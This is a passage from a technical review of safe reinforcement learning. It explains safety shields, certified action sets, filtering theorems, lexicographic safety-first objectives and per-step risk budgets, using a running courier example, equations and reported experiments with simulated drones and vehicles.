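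If the learner updates only the action the courier took, the value of walking home settles at 2 and the value of crossing stays at 10. The courier proposes the crossing on every run, the shield rejects it, and the courier walks home with 2 points. The main road is certified and would earn 7, but a learner that always proposes its highest-valued action never tries it. Goodall and Belardinelli had already seen task policies get stuck like this in robotics environments.

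The learner can instead treat the override as part of the environment and credit the result to the proposed action, as if the park led home. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, an earlier method called Recovery RL does this, but it doesn't resolve the issue. It does seem to help the courier, since the value of crossing falls from 10 towards 2 and the learner comes to prefer the road. But the learner still has no reason to stop proposing a blocked action that earns as much reward as the permitted ones. The recorded value also depends on the fallback policy, which changes as it learns.

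RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero. Its update rule for action values is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } a \text{ is certified in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the version that learns from experience, after a rejection the learner moves the value of the rejected action towards zero, then applies the same rule to the action the agent took instead. For the courier, the value of crossing the park falls towards 0, so the road has the highest value, 7. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, if $\gamma < 1$ and every reward lies between zero and some maximum, the values converge to the best that an agent restricted to certified actions can achieve.

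The rewards must not be negative, because blocked actions are worth zero and no certified action may be worth less. A blocked action can then at most tie with a certified one, and the learner can settle ties in favour of certified actions. Suppose instead that the courier loses a point for every minute on the road and earns nothing else. A 20-minute ride along the main road is worth $-20$ and the blocked crossing is worth 0, so the learner prefers the crossing. The error also spreads backwards, because the maximum in the update makes arriving at the park look free. The values still converge, since convergence only needs the rewards to be bounded, but to the wrong numbers.

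The paper's media-streaming benchmark has average returns of about $-21$ to $-23$ under RECREG, so the optimality result does not cover it in that form. Adding a constant to every reward would fix this if all runs had the same length, but if runs can end early, the constant also rewards the agent for prolonging them. Giving blocked actions a value of minus infinity would work with any rewards. The barrier value of Castellano and colleagues does this, which amounts to masking those actions.

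The zero also makes the learner undervalue states where no action passes. The fallback action that the agent will take there gets a value of zero, although it might soon lead back to states with higher reward. RECREG's task policy therefore has an extra incentive to avoid these states, which may reduce its reward. In the planning MDP of Maeda and colleagues, by contrast, a forced action keeps its true value.

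When the transition probabilities were known, 99.7 per cent of RECREG's runs in a small Pac-Man game were safe, above the required 99 per cent. Only 89.4 per cent were safe when the agent had to learn the danger from experience, without a model. The override is the same in both cases, so the shortfall probably comes from the safety measure. It is harder to judge how much the zero rule contributes, because the paper's ablation study varies other parts of the method. The pseudocode for the neural-network version doesn't include the rule.

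### Moving to the nearest certified action

Overrides can also be abrupt. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports tests of model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy whenever the proposed action fails a check. In a lane-keeping task, the vehicle repeatedly drove right along the limit until the shield steered it sharply away. The vehicle broke the limit in about 2 per cent of runs, apparently because of this rapid switching.

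If actions are continuous, a smaller correction may be enough. Suppose the courier is approaching the canal and any braking of at least 0.6 metres per second squared is certified. The task policy proposes 0.2 and the fallback policy would brake at the maximum of 1. An override applies 1, while a projection applies 0.6. In general, a projection replaces the proposal $\pi(s)$ with

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u \in K(s)} \lVert u - \pi(s) \rVert^{2},$$

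where $K(s)$ is the set of certified actions in state $s$. If this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, there is exactly one nearest action and a computer can find it quickly. The difficulty is describing $K(s)$ in a system with many dimensions, where nobody can compute the safe set on a grid.

### PS2-RL: certifying states by simulating the fallback policy

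PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, never computes the safe set explicitly. It requires known, deterministic equations of motion of the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the control $u$ enters linearly.

The designer picks a state where the system can rest or cruise, such as a drone hovering 2 metres above the ground. Near that state, a simple linear controller can keep the system inside a small ellipsoid forever, which can be proved with standard control theory. This ellipsoid is the base region. For the drone, it reaches a height of 2.49 metres, well below a ceiling at 3 metres.

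Outside the base region, the fallback policy is a neural network trained to reach that region without failing on the way. It scores $\beta^{N}$ if it arrives safely after $N$ steps and 0 if it fails or never arrives. With $\beta = 0.92$, arriving in 10 steps scores 0.43 and arriving in 20 scores 0.19, so the policy learns to arrive quickly. The score does not depend on the task reward, but the training states can still depend on the task. For the drone, Yun and colleagues drew these states from around the path of a policy trained to fly the required manoeuvre.

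*Certification by simulation.* A state $x$ belongs to the certified region if the fallback policy, simulated from $x$ for a fixed time $T$, avoids every failure state and finishes in the base region:

$$C_T = \{x : \Phi(x,t) \text{ is not a failure for any } t \in [0,T], \text{ and } \Phi(x,T) \in B\}.$$

Here $\Phi(x,t)$ is the simulated state after time $t$ and $B$ is the base region. The simulations covered one second for the vehicle and two for the drone. The neural network needs no verification, because a state is certified only if its own simulated path succeeds. A badly trained network makes the certified region smaller without making it wrong.

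The second phase has to keep the system inside this region. At every control step, a program simulates the fallback policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in the present action would shift the whole path. It then limits how fast each safety margin along the path may shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the margin does. In the experiments, a margin of $h$ could shrink by at most $4h$ per second. If the predicted path passed half a metre below the ceiling, that margin could shrink at up to 2 metres per second, but at 5 centimetres the limit was 0.2 metres per second.

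These limits are linear inequalities in the action, so the certified actions form a convex set. The set is never empty inside the certified region, because following the fallback policy leaves the predicted path unchanged and shrinks no margin along it. For the drone, the program solves a problem with four control variables and 110 inequalities in about 0.6 milliseconds per decision.

Yun and colleagues make the projection the last layer of the task policy. The environment and the learning algorithm receive only projected actions, and the projection is differentiable, so training can adjust the network based on the effect of its corrected output. The network learns to perform well with the correction in place, but may still need it. When a proposed action lies beyond a limit, moving it directly away from the limit hardly changes the projected action, so training does little to bring the proposal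 back inside.

An experiment on the drone is consistent with this. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no run was safe. When they trained without the layer and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than with the layer present throughout.

### The decomposition theorem

Let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ be all the policies that never fail from any permitted starting state, and $\Pi_{\text{cert}}$ those that always choose an action meeting the limits above. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^{*}$ the result of solving both phases exactly. Yun and colleagues prove that

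$$\Pi_{\text{cert}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(\pi^{*}) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{cert}}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi).$$

The chosen policy $\pi^{*}$ is safe, and no certified policy earns more reward. It is also one of the best safe policies if $\Pi_{\text{cert}}$ contains any of them. The converse holds because $\pi^{*}$ is itself certified.

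The safety claim is the most useful in practice because it doesn't depend on exact optimisation. If every run starts in the certified region and the model is correct, the projected policy is safe even when the network in front of the projection layer is untrained. The two claims about reward require both phases to be solved exactly, which neural network training does not guarantee.

The condition for a global optimum is hard to check without already knowing the best safe policy. Enlarging the certified region helps but may not be enough. The limits on shrinking margins also exclude some safe behaviour inside the region, such as flying fast towards the ceiling and braking at the last moment. A separation theorem, discussed in the next section, gives conditions under which splitting the problem into two phases does not reduce the reward.

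### Experiments with a vehicle and a drone

Both test tasks reward the agent for following a path that leaves the permitted area. In the lane task, a simple vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line while the path weaves 2.5 metres to either side. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly within the limit, and stayed at the limit whenever the path went beyond it, would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. In the drone task, which has a ten-dimensional state, the path is a vertical loop that includes a full flip and peaks at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling.

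Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each trained policy on 1,000 runs. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the path, measured sideways for the vehicle and in all directions for the drone.

| Method | Lane: safe runs | Lane: error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned fallback policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
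| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Large fixed penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adjustable price on harm | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The first two rows differ only in the fallback policy, so they show how much reward a larger certified region can add. In the lane task, the learned fallback policy certified 33 per cent of the states tested, compared with 23 per cent for the hand-designed one. For the drone, the learned policy certified 84 per cent of states near the intended path, compared with 60 per cent. The gap was widest just below the ceiling, where the drone needs the room for its task, at 69 against 36 per cent. In a separate vehicle test with a longer simulation time, the learned policy certified 98 per cent of the largest possible region at 5 metres per second.

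With the learned fallback policy, however, the vehicle's speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 metres per second, because the reward weighted position much more heavily than speed. In the drone task, the large fixed penalty came close to complete safety, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres. But it doesn't guarantee safety, and its position error was almost twice that of PS2-RL.

Adding two walls to the drone task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. All runs were again safe. For the original drone task, training the fallback policy used to keep the drone safe took 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Training the task policy to earn reward then took almost 13 hours.

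All these runs were simulated with the same equations of motion that the projection layer used for its predictions. They confirm that the method works when the model is exact, but they do not test how well it works with a gust of wind, a worn motor or a faulty altitude reading. For more complicated machines, Yun and colleagues suggest replacing the equations with a differentiable simulator. The inequalities would then be only approximate, so the designer would have to add safety margins.

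## Why the split can lose no reward when no failure is allowed

If failure must have probability zero and the certified set contains every safe action, the best policy within the certified set is also the best safe policy overall. Otherwise, restricting an agent to certified actions could rule out the best safe policy.

### Safe policies as combinations of safe actions

Suppose the courier is again riding towards the canal. Each second they can brake, hold their speed or speed up, changing it by at most 1 metre per second, and they then travel at the new speed for one second. The safe set contains the states from which braking every second stops them before the water. They need 3 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, and 6 metres from 4 metres per second.

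An action is safe if every state it may lead to is in the safe set. At 3 metres per second, the safe actions are:

| Distance to the canal | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| 3 metres to just under 6 | Brake |
| 6 metres to just under 10 | Brake, hold |
| 10 metres or more | Brake, hold, speed up |

For example, holding speed at 6 metres leaves the courier 3 metres from the water at 3 metres per second, which is just enough room to stop.

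A policy that starts in the safe set has zero probability of failure exactly when it chooses a safe action in every state it can reach. For a finite model, the proof takes three steps:

1. If the policy chooses only safe actions, every next state is in the safe set, and so is the one after that, for ever. The safe set contains no failures, so the policy never fails.
2. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. From any state outside it, every policy therefore has a positive probability of failing.
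3. Suppose the policy can reach a state where it sometimes takes an unsafe action. Its probability of failure is at least the probability of reaching that state, times the probability of taking the action there, times the probability of then leaving the safe set, times the probability of failing from outside. All four numbers are positive, so their product is too.

Whether an action is safe in one state therefore doesn't depend on what the policy does in other states. If three states have one, two and three safe actions, there are $1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$ ways to choose one for each state, and all six are safe. Writing $\Omega$ for the safe set and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$, the safe deterministic policies form a product:

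$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \prod_{s \in \Omega} A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Policies that choose at random among safe actions are also safe. The product leaves out policies that would act unsafely in a state they never reach, but excluding them loses no reward, because choices in unreached states earn none.

The reward-seeking phase can therefore maximise reward state by state over the restricted menus:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V^{*}(s')\big].$$

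This is the equation of an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. A finite MDP of this kind always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, so the courier never needs to randomise between routes, unlike when the limit on harm was 0.02.

Several papers contain versions of this result. Castellano and colleagues proved in 2020 that an agent can learn the barrier value separately from the ordinary value. Heck and colleagues state that, when no failure is allowed, a shield that permits exactly the safe actions makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe, even one that randomises or takes past events into account.

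### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to continuous states and to agents that learn without knowing about the filter. Its *perfect filter* $\phi$ takes the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$, and returns the action that the agent will carry out. In every state of the safe set, $\phi(s,a)$ is safe, and it equals $a$ if $a$ was already safe.

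As in Recovery RL, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. When the filter replaces an action, the learner credits the result to its own proposed action.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Every run starts in the safe set, which must not be empty.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect.

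Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

1. Every run stays in the safe set from the first step of training, whatever actions the learner proposes.
2. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest value achievable in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

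The safety claim holds because a perfect filter returns only safe actions. The filtered environment is an ordinary MDP, so the convergence claim also holds if the algorithm's usual conditions are met there, such as trying every action often enough.

The optimality claim follows from an equality between two maximisations:

$$\max_{a \in A}\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma V(s')\big] \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

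On the left, the learner proposes any action, and $s'$ is the state that the filtered action leads to. On the right, the agent chooses directly from the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter can return any safe action and never returns an unsafe one. The best value in the filtered environment and the best value of any safe policy therefore satisfy the same equation. When $\gamma < 1$, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal.

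The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. The best achievable reward is the same whether the filter switches to the fallback policy or moves to the nearest safe action. The theorem covers only the end point of training, so the choice of substitute can still affect how fast the agent learns.

The assumption that the filter never changes rules out the outdated values that kept the courier proposing the park crossing. But the learner may still propose blocked actions, so the guarantee applies only to the policy and the filter together.

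### Experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

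The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for an exact calculation of the safe set. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a safety value, and built two filters from them:

- The *simulating filter* simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action if the car safely comes to a near standstill within that time, since a stationary car can stay safe for ever.
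- The *learned-value filter* reads the learned safety value and switches to the fallback policy when the value is below a threshold.

They trained the task policy under each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run and the agent lost all later reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected harm. They ran each method with five random seeds and made the main comparison after 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

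| Method | Goal: violations | Goal: reward | Circle: violations | Circle: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, simulating filter | None | Similar to SAC alone | None | Highest |
| SAC, learned-value filter | Some, fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC alone | Some, fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Second most | Similar to both filtered versions | Most | Below the simulating filter |
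| CPO | Most | Much lower, but level after longer training | Second most | Very low, but similar to SAC alone after longer training |

The simulating filter had zero violations, which is consistent with the safety claim. But it presumably made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the task, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the filter's model is wrong. The learned-value filter allowed some violations because its neural network only approximates the true safety value.

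The rewards are weaker evidence for the optimality claim because nobody knows the highest reward that a safe policy could earn in these tasks. The experiments show only that filtering did not lower the reward relative to the baselines. The simulating filter also blocks safe actions from which this particular fallback policy can't stop the car within 100 steps.

In the Circle task, the simulating filter even seemed to help. Oh and colleagues suggest that this task rewards speed, which makes an unfiltered car hit the wall more often, so the filter prevents crashes that would take up training time. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the filter had less effect on the speed of learning.

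The comparison also leaves out the training done for the safety-evaluation phase. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as they used in the main comparison. This training probably involved many collisions, which the violation counts don't include. They also chose the threshold for the learned-value filter by testing several and keeping the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations, so the filter was not fully independent of reward.

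### When the filter certifies too little

A filter can be perfectly safe and still lose all the reward. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an example that has two safe states, which we can call A and B, and one failure state. The agent chooses between two controllers at each step:

| Controller | From A | From B | Reward per step |
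|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Stays in A | Fails | 0 |
| Experimental | Moves to B | Returns to A | 1 |

An agent that always uses the experimental controller moves back and forth between A and B and never fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points. But suppose the designer makes the cautious controller the fallback policy and certifies only the states from which that controller can stay safe. Then B is uncertified, so the filter blocks the experimental controller in A. This rules out every policy that earns reward, even though half the safe states are certified.

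A perfect filter would certify B as well, with the experimental controller as the only safe action there.

As with PS2-RL, a small certified set loses no reward if it contains one of the best safe policies. A filter that closes the whole towpath loses the courier nothing if their best route never goes near the canal, but it could lose them a lot of reward if that route follows the towpath. A designer who ignores reward in the safety-evaluation phase can't tell which case applies.

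Miller and colleagues also measured how much caution can limit the use of an experimental controller. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where one vehicle follows another at a safe distance, they compared two ways of switching between that controller and a cautious one. The first was a rule that switched to the cautious controller if the experimental one might take the vehicle out of the states from which the cautious one could recover. The second was a policy trained with a large penalty for failure. Neither method failed in 100 randomised scenarios, but the recovery rule used the experimental controller only 19.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for the trained policy. Part of the gap came from the recovery rule's cautious predictions of where the vehicle might go.

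In a harder task with an obstacle, the trained policy used the experimental controller less than the rule-based method did (52.5 against 77.9 per cent). Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe policy but not the best one. The rule was also looser in this task, because it checked only for collisions within a limited time, not whether the cautious controller could recover.

### Requirements the theorem does not cover

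The theorem does not help if the safe set is empty. Suppose every street has some ice, and even a courier standing on the pavement has a tiny chance of being hit by a skidding car. Every action then carries some risk, so no policy meets a zero limit and a perfect filter has no safe action to return.

This is a common situation in control engineering, where the standard model of random disturbances is the Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that such disturbances have no upper limit. For a drone hovering in a corridor, a gust more than ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$, which is negligible in practice but not zero.

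Long runs make the problem worse. If the drone's chance of failing in each second never falls below one in a million, it has at least a 63 per cent chance of failing within 12 days and will certainly fail eventually. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore describes the probability of leaving the safe region within a limited time as a more promising target.

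A designer who wants to keep the zero limit can assume that disturbances never exceed a certain size. Oh and colleagues defend this approach because engineers often design real systems around disturbances of unknown but limited size. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that known limits on disturbances are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious.

Both positions seem reasonable, because the filter guarantees zero failures only while gusts stay within the assumed limit, and choosing that limit is a decision about risk. Suppose gusts are Gaussian and independent, and the drone makes ten decisions a second. Gusts will exceed a limit of three standard deviations about every 37 seconds, and a limit of five about every two days. The wider limit is more realistic, but it shrinks the safe set.

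The product structure also holds only for rules about avoiding something, and Miller and colleagues show that it fails for rules about reaching something. Suppose the courier must visit the depot at least once but earns points only elsewhere. Because of discounting, a later visit always loses less reward than an earlier one, so every policy that visits the depot is worse than one that goes later. A policy that never goes breaks the rule, so there is no best policy. No menu of permitted actions can enforce the rule either, because the courier can always go to the depot later, so no single action breaks it.

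### Ranking safety strictly above reward

A zero limit is closely related to a *lexicographic* ranking, which orders policies by their probability of safety and uses reward only to choose between equally safe ones. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. The ranking and the zero limit select the same best policies if some policy has zero probability of failure. If every policy carries some risk, none meets the zero limit, but the ranking still selects the least dangerous.

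*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what such a ranking implies about preferences. Standard utility theory shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be expressed as the average of a single number. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Suppose A is a 10-point delivery, B is a 7-point delivery and C is a fatal accident. Under continuity, there is some probability of C at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any positive probability of C makes the gamble worse than B. They prove that representing these preferences requires two numbers, one for safety and one for reward, with safety always taking priority.

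A single number can still be enough in a particular environment. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems where an agent that leaves the safe set always fails within some fixed number of steps. It proves that a large enough finite penalty for failure makes every optimal policy safe, and that these policies earn as much reward as any safe policy can. With a zero limit, the one-phase approach can therefore find the same policies as the two-phase approach. This doesn't contradict Shakerinava and colleagues, who wanted a reward that would work in every environment.

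The difficulty is knowing how large the penalty must be. In the formula of Massiani and colleagues, it grows exponentially with the time that failure can take after the agent leaves the safe set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalties that the formula guarantees to be large enough in the worst case are:

| Longest time to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
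| 10 steps | About 23 |
| 50 steps | About 2,100 |
| 100 steps | About 420,000 |

Random outcomes can make the required penalty much larger. Miller and colleagues' formula for this case also divides by the smallest probability of any path of a given length, so an unlikely route to failure can require a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues warn that such penalties can make learning numerically unstable and discourage exploration. Certifying actions first removes the need to choose a penalty.

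Geibel and Wysotzki objected to penalties because someone has to decide how much plant output is worth a life. Strict priority avoids that decision. It also keeps the best policies simple. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard discounting conditions, a finite lexicographic MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. In a constrained MDP with a positive limit, the best policy may depend on where runs usually start. Oh and colleagues add that a limit on expected harm still permits rare catastrophes, whereas engineers often need to state conditions under which a given kind of failure will never happen.

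The main argument against strict priority is that it gives up any amount of reward for the smallest gain in safety. Suppose one route has a fatal accident rate of 1.00 in a million and earns 10 points, while another has a rate of 0.99 in a million and earns 0.1 points. A lexicographic ranking places the second route higher, though few people would choose it. When outcomes are random, two policies rarely have exactly the same risk, so reward would hardly ever affect the choice. If the risks are learned estimates, the ranking may also depend on estimation error.

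Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. Strict priority seems most reasonable when the agent can realistically avoid failure altogether, as with a robot arm that must stay within its torque limits. It is much harder to defend when every option carries some risk.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present a family of algorithms that maximise one reward, then a second without giving up any of the first, and prove that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the idea to learning from recorded data. One experiment put avoiding crashes first, avoiding speeding second and reward third, and another swapped the first two. In both, training reduced the top-priority harm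 first, then the other, and then improved the reward.

In its benchmark results, however, *LexiSafe* counts any policy with measured harm below 1 as safe. Some tolerance is hard to avoid when harm is random or estimated, and it keeps reward from becoming irrelevant. But any tolerance above zero is a risk limit, and a policy that combines individually safe actions can exceed it.

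## How safe steps can add up to an unsafe policy when some risk is allowed

Suppose the courier's route has ten stretches of road, and they can ride each one fast or slowly. Setting off fast on a stretch earns 1 point and carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that ends the run. Riding slowly earns nothing and is safe. The *risk budget*, the maximum probability of an accident allowed over the whole run, is 5 per cent.

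A designer computes the threat function with a baseline policy that always rides slowly, and certifies every action whose threat is at most 5 per cent. Riding fast has a threat of 1 per cent on every stretch, so it is always certified. The reward-seeking phase therefore produces a policy of riding fast ten times, which has an accident probability of $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$, almost twice the budget.

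Each threat value is correct. If the courier rides fast now and slowly for the rest of the route, the probability of an accident is 1 per cent. But each calculation assumes that the courier will return to the baseline policy after the current stretch, and the courier rides fast on every stretch.

Every point in this example comes with a 1 per cent chance of an accident, so a policy's accident probability is one hundredth of its expected reward. No policy within the budget can therefore earn more than 5 points on average. Riding fast on exactly five stretches earns 4.9 points on average, with a 4.9 per cent risk of an accident.

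A more dangerous baseline can solve the problem. The baseline can't be made safer, because always riding slowly is already the safest policy. If the baseline is always to ride fast, the threat of riding fast includes the risk of all the later stretches, so it is 5.9 per cent with six stretches left and 4.9 per cent with five left. The courier then has to ride slowly for the first half of the route and may ride fast for the second half, which keeps the total risk at 4.9 per cent. This works because no policy is more dangerous than the baseline, so once riding fast passes the check, the rest of the run stays within the threshold whatever the courier does.

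The random baseline that Maeda and colleagues used may have helped in a similar way. The trained agents had a measured crash rate of zero on the original circuit and in the original room, probably because the overstated threat values left plenty of slack. But this slack is not guaranteed, because a random driver is not the worst possible driver.

### How threat grows with distance from the baseline

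Maeda and colleagues bound the extra danger by how far the agent's policy $\pi$ departs from the baseline $\eta$. They measure this with the total variation distance,

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \eta(a \mid s)\big|,$$

which is 0 if the two policies behave identically in state $s$ and 1 if they have no action in common. A courier who rides fast with probability 0.3 is at distance 0.3 from the baseline that always rides slowly.

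The derivation replaces the baseline with the agent's policy one step at a time. Let $x$ be the threshold for single actions:

1. The first action has passed the check, so taking it and then following the baseline has a threat of at most $x$.
2. Suppose the agent also uses its own policy at a later step, in a state where some action passes. The threat can rise only through actions that the agent chooses more often than the baseline does. Their extra probability adds up to $D(s)$ and each has a threat of at most $x$, so the rise is at most $x\,D(s)$.
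3. In a state where no action passes, the agent takes the action with the smallest threat. This can't be worse than the baseline's choice, so the rise is zero at most.

Adding up the steps gives Maeda and colleagues' Theorem 1, here with the same threshold throughout the run:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_0(s_0) \;\le\; x\Big(1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \beta^{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s_t)]\Big).$$

The distance $D(s_t)$ counts as zero in states where no action passes. For accidents that end the run, $\beta$ can be set to 1.

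In the ten-stretch example, any threshold of at least 1 per cent lets the courier ride fast. If $x = 0.01$ and the courier always rides fast, the distance is 1 on every stretch and the bound is $0.01 \times (1 + 9) = 0.10$. The true probability of an accident is 0.096. If the courier could continue after an accident, the expected number of accidents would be exactly 0.10. Maeda and colleagues point out that some environments attain their bound exactly, so it cannot be tightened in general.

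### Dividing the budget by the length of the run

The bound depends on the agent's policy, which does not exist yet during the safety-evaluation phase. Maeda and colleagues therefore assume the worst, a distance of 1 at every step. Their Corollary 2 sets the threshold at

$$x^{*} = \frac{c}{1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\beta^{t}},$$

where $c$ is the limit for the whole run. If the baseline's own threat at the start is at most $x^{*}$, every policy in the planning MDP meets the limit. The formula contains neither the reward nor the agent's policy, so a designer can fix the threshold before the search for reward begins.

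For the courier, the threshold is $0.05/10 = 0.5$ per cent. Riding fast has a threat of 1 per cent, so it is ruled out on every stretch and the courier earns nothing. The guarantee holds, but the courier could have ridden fast on five stretches and stayed within the 5 per cent budget.

Equal division works much better if the agent can take risk in small amounts. Suppose the courier could also ride at a moderate speed, with a 0.5 per cent risk on each stretch. They could do so on all ten, for a total risk of 4.9 per cent.

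The threshold also shrinks as runs get longer. With a limit of 5 per cent, it is:

| Length of run | No discounting | $\beta = 0.99$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.77% |
| 100 steps | 0.05% | 0.079% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.005% | 0.050% | 0.50% |

Without discounting, the threshold tends to zero because the corollary allows for an agent that departs from the baseline at every step. Maeda and colleagues see this as an instance of the law of large numbers, since any accident with a positive probability will eventually happen. That is true of an agent that keeps taking the same risk, but a courier who rides fast on only five stretches out of a thousand has a 4.9 per cent chance of an accident. Discounting keeps the threshold above $c(1-\beta)$, but only by giving late accidents little weight.

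A designer can do better by limiting how often the agent departs from the baseline. If the distance from the baseline never exceeds $z$ after the first step, the undiscounted threshold becomes $c/(1+(T-1)z)$. Suppose the baseline takes over at random with probability 5/9 on each stretch after the first, so that $z = 4/9$. The threshold rises to exactly 1 per cent, which allows riding fast. A courier who rides fast whenever they have the choice earns 4.9 points, with a risk of 4.9 per cent.

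Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also start from a baseline policy, but they limit the average risk of a choice instead of the risk of each action. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the baseline's expected harm from the limit, and divide what remains by the baseline's expected run length. This gives an allowance per step, which for the courier is 0.5 per cent.
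2. For each state, let $L(s)$ be the baseline's expected future harm plus the allowances for all the steps still to come.
3. In each state, let the agent use any action probabilities for which the expected harm now, plus the expected value of $L$ in the next state, is at most $L(s)$.

The function $L$ is a *Lyapunov function*, a term from control theory for a quantity that can fall but never rise as a system runs. Here this holds on average. Since $L$ starts no higher than the limit, the expected harm over the whole run can't exceed the limit.

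Under this rule, the courier can ride fast on each stretch with a probability of just over one half. This uses the full 5 per cent of allowed risk and earns 5 points, the most any policy can. Corollary 2 sets the same limit of 0.5 per cent per stretch, but the courier earns nothing under it because it rules out riding fast, which carries a 1 per cent risk, however rarely the courier would do it.

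Limiting single actions also reduces reward in larger problems. Chow and colleagues tested several methods on a grid of 625 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal while crossing obstacles no more than a permitted number of times on average. Methods that replaced the overall limit with a stricter one for each step were safe, but they earned little more than the initial baseline, which only minimised harm. An algorithm that recomputed $L$ around each improved policy was also safe and consistently performed well, but it had to evaluate safety again after every update, which the two-phase approach is meant to avoid.

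### Step-by-step limits that add up to the budget

The limit doesn't have to be the same at every step. RECREG's shield compares the risk of each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, with a limit $\epsilon_t$ for that step. Theorem 1 of Goodall and Belardinelli concerns a total budget $\epsilon$ and has two conditions:

- The fallback policy's own failure probability is below $\epsilon$ from every starting state.
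- The limits $\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots$ add up to at most $\epsilon$.

The theorem states that the shielded agent then fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes.

The proof uses a union bound. After each certified action, the agent follows the fallback policy until the shield certifies another action. During this part of the run, the agent does exactly what the shield's calculation assumed, so the probability of failing there is less than $\epsilon_t$. The probability of failing at any point in the run is therefore at most the sum of these limits.

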